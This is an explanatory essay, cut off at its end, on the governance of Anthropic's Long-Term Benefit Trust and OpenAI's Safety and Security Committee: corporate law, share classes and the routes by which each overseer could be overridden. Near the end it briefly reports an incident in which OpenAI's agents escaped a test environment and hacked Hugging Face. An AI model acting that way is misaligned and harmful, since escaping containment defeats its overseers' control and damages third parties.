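# Independent trustees and oversight bodies inside frontier AI companies

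## What an oversight body inside a company is, and what to ask of it

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI systems, are accountable under company law mainly to their shareholders. Two of them, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), have also placed people inside their corporate structure whose job is to protect the public interest. Such an inside overseer may be a trustee, a director or a committee of the board. External third parties, such as evaluators, auditors, inspectors and regulators, may examine the same risks but have no role in the company's governance.

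Anthropic's overseer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds Class T stock, a special share class that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that this majority was four of seven. OpenAI's overseer is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business. The SSC can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

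The Trust chooses people, and the SSC can rule on products. To judge either of them, a reader needs to know some company law, because an overseer inside a company has only the powers that the company's legal documents and the law behind them give it.

### Who runs a company

Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, shareholders elect a board of directors, which manages the business or directs those who do. The board picks and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires the rest of the staff. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Whoever elects the directors can therefore replace the chief executive through the board, but cannot order the chief executive to cancel a product.

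A board may delegate some of its work to a committee of one or more directors. The committee can then use all the board's powers to manage the company, to the extent that the board's resolution or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) allow, but it cannot change the bylaws. The board can ordinarily take back by resolution any powers it gave by resolution, unless the company's charter or a promise to an outsider prevents it.

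Shares need not all carry the same votes. The charter, the founding document a company files with the state, can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and it can give those directors more than one vote each. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. This is the legal basis for the Trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock at Anthropic, only one of them for sale. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither that share nor the Trust's stock gives its holder any claim on profits.

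Directors also owe the corporation and its shareholders two duties, loyalty and care, according to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*. Loyalty means acting for the company rather than for oneself, and care means getting informed before deciding. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a ruling of Delaware's business court, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) restated the rule that directors of an ordinary company must seek the greatest long-run value for shareholders, and may consider other people only as a means to that end. A board that wanted to hold back a profitable AI model because strangers might get hurt would need a reason based on shareholder value, such as the risk of lawsuits or a ruined reputation. Such reasons are often easy to find, and Delaware courts generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. But only shareholders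 can elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced the Trust, and directors are often paid partly in shares.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and the benefit named in its charter is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's commercial arm became a PBC in October 2025. The form dates from 2013, and the law firm Weil, in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, counted nearly two dozen PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to soon.

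Until July 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on what duties a PBC's directors owe. Cook decided the first case, which concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students that was short of cash. Two of its existing lenders offered new money on terms that would raise their combined holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. Some of the shareholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better offer.

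If MPower had been an ordinary company, the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, would have required its directors to seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that directors of a PBC have no such duty, because they must weigh other interests against price. He left open whether courts should still examine a sale of control more strictly than other decisions, and dismissed the claim under a safe harbour in the PBC statute. The safe harbour protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last test is very hard to fail, because Cook treated it as a question of waste, which in Delaware means that the company got essentially nothing for what it gave.

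The ruling gives significant protection to a board that wants to put safety ahead of revenue. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read it as granting informed and disinterested boards significant protection and flexibility. (Amy Simmerman also helped to draft the Trust.) But the same provision could also protect a board that considered the public interest and gave it very little weight. The court never found that MPower's directors had weighed the students' interests. As the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains, the directors won because the plaintiffs had not properly alleged a failure to balance interests.

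Only shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing requirement. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Shareholders who sue must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a company worth $100 billion, 2% is $2 billion, so a stock market listing would lower the threshold by a factor of a thousand. The board must report on its pursuit of the public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders unless the charter or bylaws require a public report. In 2020, Delaware also made it easier for a company to stop being a PBC by dropping the special supermajority vote for conversions.

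PBC status therefore requires directors to consider the public, which is slightly more than permitting them to. But nobody outside the company can enforce that duty, and the shareholders who can may not want to. Anthropic said it went further than PBC status because the form makes it legal for directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them any incentive to serve it.

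### Trusts without beneficiaries

One way to fill the gap is to give shares with special voting rights to someone who must use them for the public benefit. An ordinary trust does not suit this job very well. Its trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who have good reason to sue if the trustees stray from their duties, but a trust for humanity has no named beneficiaries to do this.

Delaware also allows a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and needs no beneficiary. Somebody must have the right to enforce it, and the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which revised the rules in August 2025, calls that person an "enforcer". The trust's terms can name the enforcer. If they name nobody, or the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Someone with an interest in the purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove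 an enforcer, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, but a general public interest does not count. The terms may also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust.

So the founders of a purpose trust largely decide who can sue its trustees. For Anthropic's Trust, that right belongs to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, according to the Trust's lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. An ordinary member of the public is no better able to sue here than under the PBC statute.

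### Why a company would bind itself

It is a little odd for a company to create a body that can constrain it. Anthropic justified doing so by pointing to externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in a deal. The general public cannot bargain with a company over how it affects them, as customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic expected AI's effects on the public to be unusually large, while the law had yet to catch up. It said an overseer could ensure that leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic risks and secure them against hostile states, instead of yielding to pressure to put first place in the market above everything else.

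Competition makes this worse. A developer may sincerely intend to delay a dangerous model, but fear when the time comes that delay will only give the lead to a less scrupulous rival. A promise to delay is worth more if whoever made it cannot withdraw it under pressure. Employees who joined for the safety mission also want some assurance that it will outlast the next funding round, and investors want to know in advance who can interfere with their money and when. Both groups can also affect whether a board's decision stands. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors.

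Some caution is warranted because the fullest explanations of the Trust come from Anthropic and its lawyers, and having an internal overseer is good publicity for the company. Anthropic also says that commercial success and public benefit usually do not conflict, so the overseer matters only in rare and extreme cases. If that is right, we will learn very little from years without incident about whether the arrangement works.

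*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes an extra guardian as a check on the regulator. When the same inspectors deal with the same firm year after year, both sides learn to cooperate, which tends to produce better results than constant punishment. But familiarity also breeds capture, where the regulator comes to serve the firm, and sometimes corruption. The usual remedies, such as rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, destroy the cooperation as well. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose tripartism, in which a public interest group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between regulator and firm, and has the same right to sue or prosecute. The model they found easiest to picture was an elected union safety representative who walks round the factory with the government inspector. Rival groups must be able to contest the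 public interest group's place, to keep it honest. An oversight body inside a company falls well short of this model, since the company usually designs it and often picks its first members, and it has no power to prosecute. But their warning that legal rights do little for a weaker party without information and a power base of its own applies to it directly.

### Seven questions

An oversight body called a "trust", "council" or "committee" may be strong or nearly useless, depending on the answers to seven questions.

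1. Who appoints its members? Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, described relying on five such people to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

2. Who can remove them, and on what grounds? A short term of office can do the work of a dismissal. A member whose seat comes up every year has to think about whoever fills it.

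3. What can the body decide? It may be able to stop a release, choose directors, or only give advice. Choosing directors is a great power but a slow one, of limited use on the night before a launch.

4. What is it told, and how early? Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. An overseer who sees only management's summaries can approve something dangerous without anyone having broken a rule.

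5. What staff and pay does it have? Part-time members with no analysts of their own must take the company's word on technical matters, and members who receive shares have a stake in the answer.

6. Who can enforce its rights? If the company ignores a veto or withholds a document, somebody needs the standing to go to court, and the money and the motive to do it.

7. Who can abolish it or cut its powers? Any route by which shareholders, founders, employees or managers can reverse, remove or abolish an overseer is an override. "Nobody" is not obviously the best answer, because a new kind of body may turn out badly and need repair. Outsiders may also struggle to find the answer: loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the Trust's governing agreement is not public.

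A hypothetical company, Harrow AI, shows why the last question deserves as much attention as the others. Harrow is a PBC with a Release Council of three scientists. The council picks its own new members, and only a court can remove a member, and only for misconduct. The council can veto any model and sees every test result on the same day as the company's engineers. It has six analysts, a budget fixed for five years, and flat salaries with no shares. Its members can sue the company to enforce all of this. Harrow does better on six of the questions than most real companies would.

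However, the council's powers are set out in Harrow's bylaws, which the charter lets the board amend by simple majority. In March the council vetoes a model that gives beginners too much help with dangerous pathogens. A rival plans to launch in April. Harrow's board meets on a Friday, hears a presentation on the risks, and votes five to two to delete the bylaw. The model goes on sale on Monday. The scientists have the right to sue, and they do, but the judge finds that the veto no longer exists. The directors argue that the safe harbour protects them because they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a reasonable person might have agreed with.

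The board might never need to hold that vote, because three scientists who know that five directors can abolish their council over a weekend may hesitate to use the veto at all. If Harrow's founders had attached the council's powers to a class of shares in the charter, and required that class's consent to any change to those powers, the board would have had to persuade the council in March.

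## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is built

Anthropic avoided Harrow's mistake by writing the Trust's main power into the charter as a right of Class T stock, all of which the Trust holds. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment that worsens the special rights of one class of shares generally needs that class's consent as well as the usual votes, so Anthropic's directors cannot abolish the Trust on their own. Most of the argument about the Trust since 2023 has concerned how else it could be removed and who could do it.

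### The 2023 design

Soon after its founding, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021, and expected the committee to elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic used the intervening time to look for candidates and have lawyers look for weaknesses in the structure, then announced the renamed Trust in September 2023. It called the Trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to hold up as an example to others.

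The Trust is a purpose trust whose purpose matches the company's, so the trustees must aim for the same balance that the law requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. They may not put safety above everything else, and a shareholder could complain in court that they had given profit too little weight. The Trust has five voting trustees and an administrative trustee, which is a Delaware trust institution. Morley and colleagues described the administrative trustee's powers as narrow. Those powers exist to keep the Trust under Delaware's courts and law.

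Anthropic had five directors at the time, and the Trust was to elect one of them, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said it chose a gradual handover because a young company often works best with few people to consult, and because a slow start would leave time to correct a new design. Investors in the 2023 funding round and later rounds also got the right to elect a director.

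### A majority on paper

The Trust gained the right to a second board seat in July 2024 and to a third, which made a majority, in November. These dates come from a press report quoted in Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), a critical post on LessWrong. The board later grew to seven seats and the Trust's share to four.

The trustees were slow to use these rights. Their first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, came next, and then Chris Liddell, a White House official in Donald Trump's first term. The announcement of Liddell's appointment omitted who had chosen him, so loops had to work out by elimination that it was the Trust. The Trust's directors did not fill four of the seven seats until April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug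 company Novartis. By then, the trustees had been entitled to a majority for 17 months.

Kreps resigned in May, so the majority lasted less than seven weeks. His seat was still empty when loops counted the board in early October. The Trust had appointed three of the six remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held the two seats elected by ordinary shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi held the investors' seat. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the Trust's directors had disagreed with the other three that summer, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

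The delay may have an innocent explanation. It takes time to find people who can direct a company like Anthropic and have no stake in its rivals, and the trustees may have been content with the board they had. But one resignation was enough to deprive the Trust of its majority for several months, without anyone using an override. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats.

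### The trustees and their successors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

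Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, a right that Morley and colleagues compared to that of the directors of a non-profit hospital. A trustee who loses the confidence of the other four can expect to leave within a year. Before appointing a trustee, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they do not have to follow them.

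By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Lichtenberg listed three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the Trust, but he was no longer on the list nine months later. Bernanke joined in the summer and Stubbs only days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, so half of the trustees were new as the company prepared to sell shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the sale to put more pressure on the arrangement.

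None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among their fields of expertise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

### What the trustees can do

The trustees elect four directors and can remove them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They can give advice, which is likely to have some influence on the directors they elected. A separate agreement entitles them to ask the company for information and resources, with some exceptions.

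The trustees must also receive advance notice of certain actions that could change the company. loops found two examples in the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The notice is probably meant to let the trustees act through their directors before such an action happens.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions. It can do so only indirectly, through the directors it elects. Its Class T stock carries no vote on the matters that go to shareholders generally. If the trustees learned on a Thursday that Anthropic would release a model on Monday, and thought it should wait, they could call the four directors they elected, who could outvote the other three and order a delay. If those directors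 refused, the trustees would have to find replacements, remove the sitting directors and elect the new ones, who would then have to meet and vote. The model would probably be released by then, so the trustees' influence depends on having chosen the right directors long before.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a public commentary by the Trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. This is more than Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation.

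The company and large, long-standing shareholders can sue trustees who stray from the Trust's purpose. The company is unlikely to, because the trustees choose most of its board. The shareholders have more reason to sue trustees for holding back a profitable product than for allowing a dangerous one. If Anthropic refused to seat the directors the trustees chose, the Trust could go to court, because it is a shareholder and Delaware allows any shareholder to ask the Court of Chancery who validly holds a board seat.

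### The founders' share

Until 2026, investors were the main counterweight to the Trust. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that in September of that year the company asked shareholders to approve a new class of stock that would give the founders control of most shareholder votes. The prospectus of 26 October set out five classes of stock.

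| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
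| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders normally decide who gets the other three seats, because their 50.1% share outvotes all the Class A stock together. This normally leaves no directors for the public to elect. As Popular AI points out, the Trust and the founders vote separately, so the founders' 50.1% can't be meaningfully added to or compared with the Trust's four seats.

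A merger ordinarily needs approval from the board and then from shareholders with a majority of the votes. Anthropic therefore could not be sold without the consent of both the Trust's directors, who can block a merger on the board, and the founders, who can block it in the shareholder vote. But the board alone can dismiss a chief executive. If all four of the Trust's directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei, the founders could not use their 50.1% of the shareholder vote to stop them.

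The seven founders have to agree among themselves how to use their share of the votes. If no majority of them can agree, those votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders in effect decide. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, and can do so without reducing the 50.1%. Some of the donated shares may still be voted with management. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two agreements filed with the prospectus that let the chief executive vote shares belonging to charities. The charities cannot revoke these agreements.

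### A controlled company

Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" if one holder or group has more than half the votes for electing directors, and exempts it from some independence rules. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. She also chairs the board. Without the exemption, every member of the committee would have to be independent. The Trust is meant to be independent of management, yet it is the reason a manager can sit on the committee.

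Her seat matters more because the board now also has a "designated" director, whose election or removal the nominating committee can put to an employee vote. If that director held one of the Trust's four seats and employees replaced the trustees' choice with someone the trustees would not have chosen, the Trust's side would lose its four-to-three majority. If the designated director held one of the other three seats, an employee vote could not change that majority.

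The board also has a safety and risk committee, where the Trust's choices have more influence. The committee's two members in October, Narasimhan and Liddell, both joined the board through the Trust. Hastings, another director chosen by the Trust, was the lead independent director.

### Ways round the Trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust's powers. At first, the trustees and the board could do it together. That option ended when the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors, presumably because trustees could otherwise have picked directors who would approve new powers for them. The trustees and the shareholders can also make a change together, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can make one without the trustees' consent.

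The size of that supermajority became public in 2024. Stein-Perlman's newsletter post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that the charter set one threshold until November 2025, a year after the Trust gained its right to a majority, and another from then on. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that checks its entries by machine, the general threshold rose from 75% of the stock to 85%. The earlier threshold could be met in two ways, and the later rule also included a test based on 75% of the founders' voting common stock, so 85% may never have been the only way to remove the Trust.

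The 85% figure should not be applied to Anthropic as a listed company. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that allowed other shareholders to override the Trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the Trust. That is a natural place for one, because Class T's legal protection covers changes to the charter but not a rule that binds the trustees who hold the stock.

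The charter changed again for the share sale, adding the founders' and employees' classes. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If this reading is right, the power to overrule the Trust has moved from a supermajority of investors to the people who run the company and their employees.

It is unclear whether employees would side with the founders. They depend on the founders for their jobs, and many have a good deal of money in the company, so a delayed product would cost them too. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff backed the chief executive against the board that had dismissed him. But Anthropic has hired many people who care about safety, and they might refuse to help remove trustees who they thought were right. Management can change who votes, however, by hiring and dismissing employees. Rijo also found that an employee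 who leaves for a competitor loses the Class E stock, so someone who resigned in protest and joined another AI company could not vote on the dispute.

### Counting the votes

The old threshold still illustrates how much depends on which shares count. Suppose there were 1,000 general votes and ending the Trust took 85% of them. The founders' share would have 501 votes and the Class A stock 499.

The founders could block the proposal alone, because the other shareholders have only 499 of the 850 votes needed to pass it. To end the Trust, the founders would need 349 more votes, about 70% of those 499. The other shareholders could prevent this with 151 votes, about 30% of their total.

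The founders actually need slightly fewer allies, because they also own Class A stock. Lichtenberg put their holdings at about 240 million shares each. Anthropic has given 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, to a fund for public benefit, so the seven founders together own about twice that, or about 10%. If this gave them at least 50 of the 499 votes, they would need 299 of the remaining 449, or two-thirds.

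Low turnout would work in the Trust's favour if the rule counted all the votes that exist. If a quarter of the Class A votes were never cast, the 349 votes would have to come from about 374. Getting 93% of the votes cast is very hard on any contested question.

The result changes if the founders' special share does not count. If the test were 85% of Class A stock alone, the founders would start with somewhat over a tenth of the votes, since Class N shares have none. They would need more than 15% to block the proposal, so they might need support from other shareholders. Depending on which classes count, an 85% rule could let the founders protect the Trust on their own or leave them as one large shareholder among several, so the rule should specify the classes as carefully as the percentage.

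### Was the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman's 2024 argument was mainly about what Anthropic had not published. The company had said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement, but not how large it had to be or whose shares counted. The trust agreement was secret. Stein-Perlman was also puzzled that the company and its shareholders could enforce the Trust while the trustees apparently could not. Outsiders could not rule out that a few big investors could disable the Trust whenever it became inconvenient.

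Shareholders' power to enforce the trust is a limited concern. Every purpose trust needs an enforcer, and the role lets shareholders sue trustees who stray from the trust's purpose but not tell them which directors to elect.

Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, defended the shareholder override as a failsafe in case the trustees behaved badly, since the Trust was new and its members would choose their own successors. Anthropic wanted the Trust to withstand attempts to get round it when the stakes were high, but also recognised that people rarely get a new kind of institution right on the first try. It compromised by raising the threshold for an override over time, because there would later be more experience to go on and more at stake.

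I find it hard to dismiss either side, and the two may have different emergencies in mind. If the trustees fell out with the company and elected directors who wrecked it through incompetence, nearly all shareholders would want the trustees gone, and the failsafe would work as its drafters intended. But nearly all shareholders might also want the trustees gone if their directors held back a dangerous model worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Shareholders would lose a lot of money in both cases, so a supermajority vote can't show which one they are in. The threshold protects the Trust in the second case only if enough votes belong to people who care about something besides the share price.

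By the end of 2026, disclosures had answered much of this criticism. Stein-Perlman dropped one worry when the dates for the Trust's seats came out, but he remained concerned about investors' power. After reading the charter, he wrote that all his concerns still stood in some form, but that he was slightly reassured to find nothing worse. The share classes of October 2026 weakened the case against the big investors. Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N stock, which has almost no votes, and the founders can outvote everyone who holds Class A.

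Anthropic publicly filed the trust agreement on 26 October as Exhibit 99.1, one of the 33 exhibits that Rijo listed, alongside the founders' agreement. Four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz had still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. The exhibit and the new charter are better starting points than the 2024 figures for finding the current threshold and which shares count towards it.

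On paper, the Trust has a majority of board seats that investors cannot easily take away. Stein-Perlman asked whether investors could remove the Trust when it got in their way, and the same question now applies to the founders and their staff. The founders say they created the Trust to keep the company to its mission, and they may well defend it against everyone else, but the Trust is least secure in a dispute with the founders themselves.

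### Pressure without a vote

Investors and suppliers can also influence the board without any override. Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale and a private sale alongside it. About $10 billion of this came from Google's purchase of stock, and Anthropic could request another $10 billion from Google later under certain conditions. According to Rijo, Google can tie its funding to revenue targets.

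With that much cash, Anthropic could survive the loss of $10 billion in conditional funding. Its spending commitments are a bigger problem. Mowshowitz estimated that the company had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, nearly seven times what it expected to keep from the two sales. If directors delayed an important model, Anthropic would still have to pay for that computing power. This would put pressure on directors even if no shareholder threatened them, and the trustees cannot change the contracts by electing different directors.

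### When the founders leave

The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in their jointly owned company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no end date. After the founders' share disappears, ordinary shareholders could elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, in the sense that no other holder would have comparable power.

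KSL reported that the board's members would also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, with one group up for election each year. Companies once widely used this arrangement to defend against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. It could also slow the Trust. If the Trust's four directors sat in different groups, the trustees might need three years to replace them through elections alone, so their separate right to remove directors would matter more.

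Anthropic has also planned for Class T stock ending up with someone who does not share its mission. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in Anthropic's governing documents. This is a much weaker safeguard than the Trust, because the new holder could choose four of the seven directors and only shareholders could sue directors for neglecting the public benefit.

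## How OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is built

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a model's release directly, while Anthropic's trustees can hold back a model only through directors they have already chosen. The SSC was much weaker at first, when it was an advisory committee led by the chief executive.

### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, six months after dismissing and reinstating Sam Altman. Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that Altman would lead it, with the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman among its members. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety and security processes, which meant Altman was leading a review of processes he was responsible for.

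In September 2024 OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Sam Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Company leaders would brief them on the safety tests for major models. The committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns, but OpenAI said it would do this "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could act alone. The directors set out its exact powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published two years later.

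### What the attorneys general secured

In 2024 the SSC was about as secure as Harrow's Release Council. That December, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its non-profit parent to focus on charity. The non-profit would have had no more control over the business than any other minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the plan.

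Two state attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI's parent is a charity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware non-profits. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". No public official has a comparable role at Anthropic's Trust.

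In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object to a revised plan, subject to conditions. The memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, contains the fuller list. Delaware's statement includes many of the same conditions.

The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation, not of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. It can require the company to add safeguards, and it can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Otherwise, managers could answer an objection by pointing to a test that the model had passed. The Foundation and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

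On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which directors of other PBCs weigh. This rule, set in the company's charter, is stricter than anything at Anthropic, but it doesn't always favour caution. A director who thinks a new model will speed up medicine, or that a less careful rival is about to release one, can argue in good faith that the mission calls for a quick launch.

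The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he must receive whatever its directors regularly receive and anything else they get about safety. The Foundation had a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who sat only on its board.

The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock, which gives the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. (OpenAI's Class N works more like Anthropic's Class T than Anthropic's Class N.) The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors.

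### Who can enforce the conditions

The Foundation's board can't simply take back the SSC's powers, because the agreement with California is a promise to an outside party. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes about it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If Harrow's founders had signed a similar agreement with a state, the board's Friday vote would have broken it.

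| Condition | Who can enforce it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | The Foundation and the attorneys general | The Foundation gives up its Class N stock |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Shareholders, including the Foundation, and the attorneys general | A charter amendment, with California's agreement |
| The SSC has an approval right by contract | The Foundation and the attorneys general | A change to the contract, with California's agreement |
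| The SSC can halt a release | The attorneys general | A Foundation board resolution, with California's agreement |
| The chair and one other director sit only on the Foundation's board | The attorneys general | California's agreement |

Delaware attached its own conditions, so an agreement with California alone might not be enough. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its corporate governance.

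The first row of the table is the least secure. The Foundation keeps its control only while it holds the Class N stock, and its own board can decide to give that stock up. Giving it up would presumably count as a change of control, which requires at least 21 days' notice to California. That is enough time for the state to prepare a lawsuit, but the memorandum doesn't give it a veto.

Members of the public cannot enforce any of the conditions, because the memorandum covers only the two parties that signed it. Both attorneys general are elected, and a later one could agree to end the arrangement or never sue. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so California would have to ask a judge to order the Foundation to comply.

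A state can't enforce a condition without knowing that someone has broken it. The Foundation must pay for experts to help California review a proposed merger or change of mission, but no clause in the memorandum requires anyone to tell the state when the SSC approves, delays or halts a model. The company's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but the memorandum requires no such meetings with the SSC.

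California did sue in November 2026, but under other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company, and relies on the state's rules on unfair competition and public nuisance. It concerns an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

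### How a model reaches the committee

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A new model goes through four steps:

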